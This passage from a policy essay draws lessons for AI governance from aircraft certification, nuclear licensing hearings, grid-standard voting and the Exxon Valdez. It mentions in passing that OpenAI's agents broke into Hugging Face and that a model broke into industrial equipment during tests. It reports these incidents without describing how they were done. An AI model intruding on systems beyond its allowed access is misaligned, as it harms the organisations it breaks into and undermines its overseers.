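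The families also asked for the safety analysis of MCAS and the other data behind the FAA's decision. The FAA refused because the law bars it from disclosing manufacturers' trade secrets, and because manufacturers might share less if it disclosed them. It had published a technical summary of nearly 100 pages, which it thought was enough for informed comments. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld its refusal to release similar documents to a passenger group.

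The detailed engineering comments suggest that the summary was useful. But the families had learned from the first certification that documents can omit important information, and they could not check whether this had happened again. The FAA pointed out that independent experts, including some from NASA and the Air Force, had reviewed the new software, but the families had not chosen any of them. A fairer arrangement would let an expert chosen by the families read the full analysis under a confidentiality agreement. A water utility worried about an AI model's hacking abilities could use the same arrangement.

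Congress later wrote two of the refused requests into law. A 2022 law requires 737 MAX aircraft to have an additional, calculated measure of angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings, on a timetable that starts when the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10. The families had lobbied Congress for years, and legislators could draw on specific requests in the public record of comments and answers.

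### Deadlines, repairs and groundings

Airworthiness directives are useful precedents for withdrawing an AI model because they let a regulator act against a product that many businesses need, without always stopping its use immediately. A directive specifies the danger, the affected aircraft, the work they need and the deadline.

For less pressing dangers, the FAA publishes a draft order and takes comments first. It can act on a more urgent danger immediately and ask for comments afterwards. It did this with *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021), which ordered operators to fix poor electrical grounding in the 737 MAX cockpit. In an emergency, it can send the order straight to operators.

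The deadline can also vary between aircraft. In October 2019 the FAA ordered operators to inspect older 737 models repeatedly for cracks where the wings join the body, and to repair any they found. Operators had seven days to first inspect aircraft that had made at least 30,000 flights, while aircraft with between 22,600 and 29,999 could make up to 1,000 more flights before their first inspection.

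An airline that can't follow an FAA order exactly may propose another method, which the FAA can approve if it is equally safe. A comparable rule for AI might give most customers a week to stop using a faulty model, but let a hospital ask for longer if a person checked every answer in the meantime. Considering such requests after the order is issued would help customers without delaying the order.

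Sometimes the FAA grounds a whole fleet at once. It grounded the 737 MAX through a separate emergency order on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, an emergency directive grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the first aircraft returned to service about three weeks later.

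Airlines had no more warning of these groundings than Anthropic's customers had of the Claude Fable 5 suspension. They did get a published explanation, and in 2024 they soon learned what work would end the grounding. They could also use other types of aircraft.

The 2019 grounding lasted more than 20 months. The final directive of November 2020 required airlines to complete the repairs before each aircraft flew passengers again, according to a companion notice from the FAA (2020). The agency estimated that the main work would cost up to about $11,600 per aircraft, some of it under warranty. The lost flights cost far more, and by January 2020 Boeing had set aside more than $8 billion to compensate airlines. Few AI customers have the bargaining power to get similar compensation.

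### What airlines contributed to the Boeing 777

Boeing had involved its customers much more closely in planning an earlier aircraft, the 777. In 1990 it invited eight airlines to take part: All Nippon Airways, American, British Airways, Cathay Pacific, Delta, Japan Airlines, Qantas and United. They met Boeing's designers before the company had settled the main features, and some later had staff working alongside Boeing's engineers.

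The airlines changed the aircraft in practical ways. Cathay Pacific wanted a wide cabin, and British Airways wanted to be able to move the kitchens and toilets. Airline staff also noticed that the refuelling panel in the wing would be too high for their fuel trucks, which an engineer could easily miss, and Boeing moved it.

The airlines had no formal vote, but Boeing needed their orders. United's first order, in October 1990, was for 34 aircraft with options on 34 more. Small airlines and passengers had no comparable influence. The 777 went into service in 1995 and had no fatal crash until 2013, though many things besides the airline groups contributed to that record.

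Customers also influenced the 737 MAX, but less helpfully. Southwest and other airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing pilots could fly with little extra training, and Boeing designed and marketed it accordingly. Customers are good at spotting practical problems they will have to deal with themselves, but are less reliable in judging rare dangers when avoiding them would cost money. A bank or retailer helping to plan an AI model could have the same weakness, so a regulator would still need to judge safety for itself.

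### Who takes part in a crash investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, is separate from the FAA. The NTSB invites organisations to join an investigation as parties if their staff or products were involved and they can supply useful technical experts. The invited parties are typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The FAA takes part by right.

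The parties pay for their own experts, help collect evidence and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone decides the cause. Its recommendations are not binding, although the Transportation Department must reply within 90 days to those addressed to it. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming compensation cannot take part. Families are not parties either, but the NTSB keeps them informed.

Under a system like this, Hugging Face could have put its own engineers on the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke in. It could also have examined OpenAI's records directly, instead of relying on a review whose limits OpenAI had set.

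The obvious weakness of NTSB investigations is that the companies with the most to lose supply much of the expertise. The NTSB needs Boeing's engineers because nobody else understands the aircraft as well. It protects its investigations mainly by controlling the findings and what the parties to an investigation may say in public. When Boeing discussed unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation with journalists in June 2024, the NTSB let it remain a party but cut off its access to the investigation's information.

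The country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the two 737 MAX investigations, and the NTSB took part with advice from Boeing and the FAA.

### The 2020 reform and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that can move an aircraft's control surfaces without a command from the pilot. The act also requires the FAA to approve new authorised representatives individually, and bars manufacturers from interfering with their work. These rules address what went wrong with MCAS, but they do not give airlines, pilots or passengers a role in certification.

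By then there was good evidence that the FAA had become too close to Boeing. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee described "regulatory capture" and found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems.

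The inspector general also described allegations that Boeing managers had put undue pressure on staff who handled certification. According to ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*, Boeing had dealt satisfactorily with every formally reported case. This is limited reassurance, because frightened employees may not make formal reports.

A Senate Commerce Committee report found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. It also said that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. If the finding about the tests is right, Boeing was influencing the evidence for the 737 MAX's return to service while the families were asking to see it.

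The new act also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. Its members included Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer at MIT whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit that did checks for the FAA, which made retaliation against the unit's members harder but still possible.

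The Alaska Airlines accident had happened the month before. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts from the panel at the factory and not put them back. This was a manufacturing error, so it is not direct evidence about the reform of design approval, but the NTSB later criticised the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing's. The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the limit.

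In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured a colleague, who was checking aircraft on the FAA's behalf, to approve one that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Congress had tried to end this kind of pressure five years earlier. Also in September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issuing them in alternate weeks. Boeing's wider authority to check its own work on the agency's behalf runs until mid-2028.

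## Nuclear power: the right to a licensing hearing

In the United States, neighbours of a proposed reactor can contest its licence with evidence and expert witnesses, and get a written ruling. Outsiders have no equivalent right in aircraft certification, although the FAA takes comments on general rules and repairs. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to grant a hearing on request to "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding" and to admit that person as a party.

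The regulator requires a specific, supported objection as well as an affected interest. A federal appeals court accepted in 1974 that the regulator could ask for more than the statute literally requires, according to ELR's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974).

### Six groups and a rusting reactor

In July 2005 the owner of Oyster Creek, a reactor in New Jersey, applied to run it for another 20 years. Six citizens' groups were worried about the drywell, a steel shell around the reactor, where inspectors had found corrosion in the 1980s. The NRC published a notice of the application, and the groups had 60 days to ask for a hearing.

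Petitioners first had to prove standing. The NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* explains that a petitioner normally has to show a likely injury of a kind the law is meant to prevent. For new reactors and licence renewals, the agency presumes that people who live within 50 miles of the reactor, or often visit that area, meet this test. Applicants challenged the presumption in 2009, arguing that a serious accident was very unlikely. The Commission kept it, and a licensing board pointed out that without it, neighbours would have to rely on the applicant's own risk estimate to prove they had standing to question that estimate.

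Physical proximity doesn't determine who an AI model affects, so a similar right would need a different presumption. For example, a water utility might qualify for a hearing if it ran the same kind of equipment that the model had broken into during tests, but it would first have to learn about those tests.

The groups then needed an admissible contention, meaning a specific objection that was backed by facts or expert opinion and showed a genuine dispute with the applicant. They argued that the owner planned too few measurements of the steel's thickness. The owner promised more, so the licensing board dismissed the objection as resolved. The groups filed several new objections, and the board admitted one, about how often the owner would measure the thickness.

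A licensing board has three members, with legal and technical expertise. The board in this case heard witnesses in September 2007 and ruled for the owner that December. The groups appealed to the commissioners who head the NRC. The commissioners upheld the ruling in April 2009, and the NRC renewed the licence. A federal appeals court rejected the groups' last challenge in 2011. The groups lost at every level, but one of their contentions had led to extra measurements without reaching a hearing.

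Other objectors are refused a hearing. Environmental groups and Fasken, a Texas oil and land company, objected to a plan to store nuclear waste in New Mexico. The board found none of their contentions admissible, and the court upheld that decision in *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024). In 2025 the Supreme Court made admission matter more by ruling, six to three, that only parties to the NRC's proceeding can challenge the final licence in court, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025) explains. Sending comments to the NRC does not make someone a party.

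### How often intervenors succeed, and what they pay

Over the past 20 years, the NRC has granted hearing requests in 60 per cent of the proceedings in which someone filed one, according to its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). This figure overstates how often individual objections succeed, because one admissible contention is usually enough for a request to be granted, and boards reject most contentions. Even after a request is granted, the evidence may not be heard, because the parties may settle or the applicant may fix the problem first. The NRC expects about a third of contested cases to reach an evidentiary hearing over the next five years.

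The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held evidentiary hearings on four of the eight large-reactor applications for which it eventually granted combined licences, which cover both construction and operation. Intervenors failed to stop any of those eight, but the count leaves out applications that failed, such as Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland. In 2012 a licensing board upheld an objection that the applicant was entirely French-owned, which the Atomic Energy Act forbids, and the company later abandoned the application. This was a clear win for the intervenors, though the board did not find the design unsafe.

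The NRC estimates that a petitioner spends about 1,950 hours on an average contested case. At the agency's assumed hourly rate, this comes to roughly $577,000, compared with $1.8 million for the applicant. The estimate is rough because the NRC has no data on what petitioners spend. Since the early 1980s, Congress has barred the agency from paying intervenors' costs. For a utility with three computer staff, 1,950 hours is about one employee's working year.

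### Expert review and petitions for enforcement

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the NRC a second technical opinion. In 1956 an earlier version of the committee doubted the safety of a reactor planned near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, approved construction anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. In response, Congress established the committee in law in 1957, made its reports public and required public hearings on new reactors even if nobody objected.

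The committee's members are technical experts, and no seats are reserved for neighbours or local governments. Its advice does not bind the NRC, but its reports can help intervenors by identifying weaknesses they would otherwise have to pay an expert to find.

Once a plant is running, anyone can petition the NRC to order repairs or suspend the plant's licence, and doesn't have to prove standing. The agency's staff decide, and courts generally refuse to review a rejection. A 2017 audit by the NRC's inspector general found that the agency had issued no orders in response to 38 petitions filed over four years. Some petitioners may have got smaller changes, but the right to petition is still weak for someone who discovers a danger after the licensing hearing.

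### Shoreham

Suffolk County, on Long Island, got much further by refusing to cooperate. In the 1960s, the Long Island Lighting Company planned a reactor there, at Shoreham. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of each reactor. A company could not run a new plant at full power until the NRC was satisfied that the plan would protect people.

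The company needed the county's help for this because the county ran the police and many of the roads. The county legislature studied the problem and decided that no evacuation could work. Long Island is narrow, and people east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. Many people outside the official zone would probably have tried to leave too, blocking the roads.

| Date | What happened |
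|---|---|
| 1966 | The company chooses the Shoreham site and estimates the cost at about $75 million |
| April 1973 | The Atomic Energy Commission permits construction after more than two years of hearings |
| February 1983 | The county legislature votes 15–1 that a safe evacuation is impossible; Governor Mario Cuomo supports it |
| July 1985 | The NRC licenses tests at up to 5 per cent of full power |
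| 1987 | The NRC changes its rules so that it can approve a company's own emergency plan |
| February 1989 | The company agrees with Cuomo to close the plant |
| April 1989 | The NRC grants a full-power licence |
| 1992 | A state body, the Long Island Power Authority, takes over the plant for $1 |
| 1994 | Workers finish dismantling the reactor |

The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. State courts and a licensing board found that the company had no legal power to do this. The NRC then changed its rules to assume that, in a real emergency, local officials would do their best and probably follow the company's plan. That assumption was reasonable, since the police would almost certainly have responded, but officials who had never practised the plan might have carried it out badly.

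The company eventually got its licence under the new rule, but by then it had agreed not to operate the plant. Interest on the finished plant had brought the company close to bankruptcy, and it needed the state's approval to raise electricity prices. Under the settlement, it gave up the plant in return for higher prices. Long Island's electricity customers paid most of Shoreham's cost of about $6 billion. The plant had produced the equivalent of about two days' output at full power, all during tests.

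The county had also used its hearing rights, with less lasting effect. Days after the settlement, the NRC expelled it from the case for failing to cooperate over evidence, but the NRC could not make it plan an evacuation.

Refusal did not always stop a plant from opening. Massachusetts also refused to plan an evacuation for Seabrook, a reactor just over its border in New Hampshire. Its owners finished it in 1986 and had to wait until 1990 for a full-power licence, but New Hampshire had cooperated and the plant opened. The strategy depended on the state's control over the company's income as well as the evacuation rule. Few organisations affected by an AI model have anything comparable to withhold from its developer.

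### Did hearings improve safety?

Supporters of hearings can point to the Byron plant in Illinois. In January 1984 a licensing board refused the plant an operating licence because the board lacked confidence in the contractors' quality control. After an appeal, the owner presented the results of a large reinspection, which found that most of the work was sound, and the board approved the plant in October. The hearing exposed a weakness in the checks on the plant, but it did not show that the plant was dangerous.

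People within the agency sometimes agreed that intervenors helped. In 1974 an appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had no obvious reason to favour the agency's opponents, wrote that public participation had often demonstrably helped in licensing.

It is less clear whether hearings made people accept the decisions. *Citizen Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy* (Ebbin and Kasper, 1974), a study of contested cases, concluded that the outcome was effectively settled before the hearing began. By then the applicant and the regulator's staff had usually worked on the design together for months. Intervenors who put a year's work into a case they cannot win may trust the regulator less afterwards.

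### Did they cause the delays?

Critics argue that intervenors slowed the industry without making it safer. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick, presents contested hearings as long, costly litigation with little bearing on safety.

Licensing and construction got slower. According to the NRC, reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation, and those that entered in 1968 took seven years and one month. By 1981 economists expected those that had entered in 1970 to need more than 12 years. The economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa found that intervenors lengthened licensing on average. But this finding doesn't show how much of the slowdown intervenors caused, because they may have opposed the plants that already had the most problems.

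A later study, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), points mainly to other causes. It attributes 72 per cent of the rise in the cost of American reactors between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. New safety rules can raise those costs by forcing builders to change a design partway through construction, so regulators may still be partly responsible. The study did not measure the effect of hearings separately.

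The Vogtle plant in Georgia makes it easier to separate the effects of hearings from those of other problems, because the hearings were over when the NRC licensed two new reactors there in February 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of the main supplier, Westinghouse, caused far more of the delay and extra cost than any intervenor did. At Shoreham, New York's utility regulator blamed the plant owner's mismanagement for about $1.4 billion of the cost.

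Hearings were most expensive when they came after construction. The owner of a finished plant pays interest on billions of dollars until the hearing ends, and in 1981 the NRC feared that several plants would be finished before their hearings were. Combined licences, introduced in 1989, allowed most issues to be argued before construction. The Oyster Creek case took more than three years to reach the Commission's final decision, but the reactor kept running under its old licence throughout.

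The evidence suggests that hearings added some delay, much of it at a few finished plants, but cannot explain most of the increase in time or cost. Timing matters for AI too, because a developer that faces its first hearing just before release has already paid to train the model and would lose sales for every month the hearing lasted. Hearing objections while the developer was planning the training would be cheaper, though nobody would yet know exactly what the model could do.

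### Faster hearings after 2024

Congress and President Trump have both accepted the argument that hearings cause delay. The ADVANCE Act, passed in July 2024, requires the NRC to finish any hearings on certain combined licences within two years of accepting the application for review. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and on a licence renewal within a year. It also requires the agency to streamline public hearings.

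The NRC began that November by deleting a few procedural rules with immediate effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025). In 2026 it made much larger changes to both kinds of hearing.

The mandatory hearing takes place even when nobody objects. Commissioners used to hold it near the end of a review to check whether the staff's work was adequate. Since June the NRC has instead held a public meeting near the site early in the review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert objects that a staff facilitator can now run the hearing without any commissioners, that the hearing produces no findings, and that the NRC took no public comments on the change.

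Local people may find the new meeting easier to attend, and they can raise a problem before the staff decide. However, the old hearing let commissioners question their own staff about completed work, and the new meeting cannot replace that because it takes place before the work is done.

The NRC published new rules for contested hearings on 3 November 2026, covering cases announced from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency expects most cases to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Boards used to wait for NRC staff to finish their review before hearing evidence, but they must now start as soon as practicable after admitting a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, as saying the hearing would "never be the long pole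 in the tent", meaning the step that holds up the rest of the process.

The final rules are more favourable to intervenors than the draft. After public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations, which would have hurt small groups most. It also dropped a requirement to argue the substance of each objection before the board decided whether to admit it. The tests for standing stay the same. In the draft, the NRC also asked whether to replace contentions with a system in which anyone with standing could comment and get a decision, but the final rules keep them.

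The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, favoured keeping the public's chance to object while strictly excluding immaterial issues (*NIA Public Comments*). The rules broadly follow that approach. Their main drawback for intervenors is reduced access to information. Intervenors may have to present their evidence before they can read the staff's completed safety review, and late objections must pass a stricter test. NRC staff also no longer have to assemble a file of documents for the hearing. The agency says most of the material is on its website, but small groups have to find it there themselves.

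The order also reduced expert review. On 17 November the NRC published a rule limiting the safeguards committee to the work the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would lose its routine role in licence renewals and its power to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

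### France's local commissions

In France, people near a nuclear plant can ask questions for as long as it operates, without having to bring a case. A 2006 law requires a local information commission for each major nuclear site. Local elected officials hold at least half the seats, and the law reserves others for environmental groups, trade unions, experts and business representatives. The plant's operator and the safety authority attend but do not vote.

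The commissions can demand documents, pay for independent studies and arrange pollution measurements around the plant. At Fessenheim, near the German border, the commission hired its own experts to examine the reactors' ten-yearly safety reviews. This gave local people technical advice that none could have afforded alone. The state and local authorities provide most of the funding, and the commissions have long complained that it is too low.

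A commission cannot stop a plant from operating or require a repair, but it is better at following slow problems, such as a corroding steel shell, than an American hearing that ends when the regulator grants the licence. A standing commission of water utilities could follow a developer's models in a similar way, provided the developer had to answer its questions.

### Operators who inspect one another

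American nuclear companies also watch each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they understood that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is about the institute.

About every two years, the institute sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, reviews maintenance and gives the plant a rating. Chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a company's insurance costs. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the company's directors, and senior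 executives left.

American reactors became much more reliable over the following decades. The institute probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its supervision, and companies earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, despite years of visits by the institute and the NRC.

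Neighbours have no role in the institute and cannot read its reports on individual plants. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. Secrecy encourages a plant's staff to admit mistakes to their peers, but everyone else must rely on the companies to act on those mistakes.

AI developers have some of the same reasons as nuclear companies to inspect one another, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they would find it harder to share what they learned, because they compete with each other. In 1979 most nuclear companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could walk through another's control room without threatening its business. A Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's training runs would see technical details that OpenAI wants to keep from Google.

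## Power-grid standards and an Alaskan oil-terminal council: seats for affected parties

American nuclear operators inspect one another in private. The companies that run the wider power grid vote on public rules that bind them all, and their customers can vote too. In Alaska, the towns and fishing groups around an oil terminal have no vote on how it operates, but the oil industry pays for them to hire staff, commission research and visit the site.

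### How grid standards became mandatory

On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. A software fault had disabled the local utility's alarms, so its staff did not realise how quickly the problem was growing. Within hours, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario had lost power.

The American and Canadian governments set up a task force, which found that the utility had broken several of the industry's reliability rules. Those rules were voluntary, and the task force urged Congress to make them mandatory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, responded in its *Policy Statement on Matters Related to Bulk Power System Reliability* (2004), but only Congress could give the rules the force of law. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal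 Power Act.

Under section 215, FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that grew out of the industry's voluntary body, to write the standards. A drafting team, mostly industry experts, prepares the text. Registered voters then approve or reject it, NERC's independent board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back but cannot rewrite it. Once a standard is in force, a company that breaks it can be fined more than $1 million a day.

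The standards are quite specific. One that FERC approved in March 2026 requires new password protections for people who connect remotely to the grid's less critical computers, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*.

### How the votes add up

NERC's voters belong to ten segments, including owners of power lines, generators, large customers and small customers. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper on reforming the process, describes how a standard is approved. NERC accepts comments on each draft for at least 45 days. Anyone already registered can join the group that votes on the draft during the first 30 days, and voting takes place in the last 10 days. To pass, the standard needs responses from at least 75 per cent of the group and a weighted majority of two-thirds.

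NERC counts the votes within each segment separately. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1, however many votes it casts. In a smaller segment each vote adds 0.1 to the weight, so a segment with six votes has a weight of 0.6. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by the share of its voters who said yes, adds up the results and divides by the total weight:

Support = sum of (weight × yes votes ÷ all votes in the segment) ÷ sum of weights

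Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against a standard that come without an explanation.

NERC's *CIP-014-3 Ballot Result Summary* gives the votes on a proposed change to the standard for protecting important substations from physical attack.

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 43 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.581 |
| Regional grid operators | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.500 |
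| Companies that supply customers | 36 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.610 |
| Utilities that depend on others' power lines | 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.545 |
| Generators | 29 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.527 |
| Brokers and marketers | 22 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.524 |
| Large customers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small customers | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regulators and other government bodies | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Regional reliability organisations | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.400 |
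| Total (before rounding) | 147 | 108 | 6.4 | 3.888 |

Dividing 3.888 by 6.4 gives 60.75 per cent, so the proposal failed.

The transmission owners cast 29 per cent of the votes but had 16 per cent of the weight. The gap can be much larger, as a hypothetical ballot in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) shows. Transmission owners cast 240 of the 462 votes that count, and eight segments have a full weight of 1. If all 240 voted no and everyone else voted yes, the standard would get 48 per cent approval in a simple count. Under NERC's formula, it would get 87.5 per cent, because seven of the eight segments approved it, and would pass easily.

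The formula also prevents any single interest group from defeating a proposal, a goal stated in a draft of NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023). In the substation ballot, even two full segments voting unanimously against the proposal could not have blocked it if everyone else had voted in favour.

Voting by segment works less well when one company belongs to several segments. A company and its affiliates can hold one vote in each segment for which they qualify (NERC, 2026). A large utility that owns power lines and power stations, supplies homes and trades electricity could therefore vote four times. Those four segments had 4.0 of the 6.4 units of weight in the substation ballot. Some respondents to a NERC survey complained that such utilities can dominate the process.

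### The customers who don't vote

Customers had almost no influence on the substation ballot, although the rules allowed them much more. The proposal would have passed if twelve more customers, split between the two customer segments, had voted yes, whereas 29 of the 31 transmission owners that voted no would have had to switch to get the same result.

This ballot was fairly typical. NERC describes both customer segments as "chronically undersubscribed". Four of the ten segments have never reached their full weight, and the number of registered voters fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Some organisations told NERC that they could no longer keep up with the drafts.

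The water utility from the earlier examples needs electricity for its pumps, so it could probably register as a customer. NERC's rules forbid financial barriers to voting, and the utility would not have to join a trade body. But someone would have to read long technical drafts and explain any vote against them, and the utility has only three people who could do that for the computer security standards. NERC gets most of its money from charges that electricity customers ultimately pay, so the utility helps fund a process that it has too few staff to take part in.

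Customers also have reserved seats on the Standards Committee, which manages the drafting process. According to NERC's *Nominations and Elections*, every segment elects two members, so large and small customers together should have four of the 20 seats. This is a larger share than they usually have in a ballot, and it helps them influence which projects go forward, but not the vote count on a finished draft.

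### Do voters weaken or delay their own rules?

The obvious objection to this system is that companies vote on rules that will cost them money. They had good reason to act quickly after the winter storm of February 2021, when power stations and gas equipment froze, millions of Texans lost electricity and more than 200 people died. NERC later proposed a stricter cold-weather standard for generators, but more than 56 per cent of the weighted vote went against it in the first ballot, according to RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard*. Voters rejected it again before NERC's Standards Committee agreed to a shorter voting period, as RTO Insider's *Standards Committee Authorizes Shortened Ballots* reports.

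The standard eventually passed, and FERC approved it in June 2024 but ordered further changes. Later that year, NERC's board twice used a special power to complete standards after the usual process had failed to produce agreement. The first case was a standard on whether solar farms and similar generators keep running through a grid disturbance, and the second was the cold-weather changes FERC had ordered. The board had held this power for more than a decade but had never used it before 2024.

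A standard on computer models of generators took even longer. These models help grid operators predict how a power station will behave when something goes wrong. NERC started the project in 2020. The proposal got 26 per cent support in January 2023 and 44 per cent that July, according to Texas RE, the body that oversees the standards in most of Texas. FERC approved the finished work in February 2026 (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*).

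These cases are good evidence of delay but weaker evidence that companies simply wanted easier rules, since a draft can also fail because it is badly written. The rise from 26 to 44 per cent suggests that the second draft answered some of the objections. NERC also found that some people vote no because they have not read the proposal. Many survey respondents wanted to keep the two-thirds threshold as a protection against poor standards. A company that must heat its pipes in January may know of practical problems a regulator would miss, but it also has to pay for the heating.

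### FERC's order on data centres

Section 215 lets FERC order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. FERC used this power in July 2026 to address data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which can change their demand for electricity almost instantly. In Virginia in 2024, a fault on a power line led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors.

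NERC had already planned to propose rules by the end of 2026. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) made that date a legal deadline because the commission wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* quotes FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, as saying NERC's schedule was "not optional". NERC must also submit a plan for further rules by 1 March 2027.

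In April NERC proposed to register sites that used at least 20 megawatts and connected to the grid at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. By October the proposed rules covered only sites that used at least 50 megawatts and connected at 100 kilovolts or more, Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. The narrower scope could be the kind of weakening critics fear, or a sensible decision to start with the sites that can disturb the grid most.

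NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC delivered the rules before the deadline, so the order met its main purpose. Power companies thus had a vote on how an AI developer's data centre must behave on the grid, though they have none on the models trained there.

### Plans to change the voting

In February 2025, NERC's board decided that the whole process was too slow for the risks it had to address, and set up a task force to redesign it. The task force's early ideas included replacing the open ballots with a permanent group of 22 representatives, two from each of 11 sectors. A company and its affiliates would have to choose one sector, and representatives would have to explain their votes in writing. Another early idea was to replace voting with notice-and-comment, which FERC uses for its own rules.

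A permanent group would stop large utilities from voting several times and would require less work from small organisations, which could rely on their sector's representatives. But this version put large and small customers in the same sector, even though a steelworks and a household may want quite different things.

A later version of the plan would have put nearly all industry voters into three segments. APPA and TAPS (2025), two associations that mainly represent publicly owned and smaller utilities, objected that this ignored real differences between companies. Utilities that depend on other companies' power lines understandably wanted to keep a separate voice, because the owners of those lines might prefer rules that shift costs onto the utilities that use them.

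States have a separate advisory route. Western governors used section 215 to create a regional body, WIRAB, that can advise NERC and FERC. WIRAB (2026) gave its views on the reforms in February. NERC's board accepted the task force's final recommendations that month, according to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. The recommendations include simpler balloting and a regular schedule for deciding which standards to work on first. NERC then scheduled a vote on the detailed rule changes for 16 to 26 October 2026, according to Texas RE, so the existing voters had a say on whether to change their own voting power.

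### The Exxon Valdez and a council for the people nearby

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, on Alaska's southern coast, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil reached about 1,300 miles of shoreline and ruined much of the year's fishing. Under the industry's plan, a barge with response equipment should have arrived within about five hours, but it took more than twice as long.

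Hours before the spill, Riki Ott, a local marine biologist who fished for a living, warned a meeting in the port of Valdez that a large spill was likely. She and other residents had no formal way to make the terminal's operator act on such a warning.

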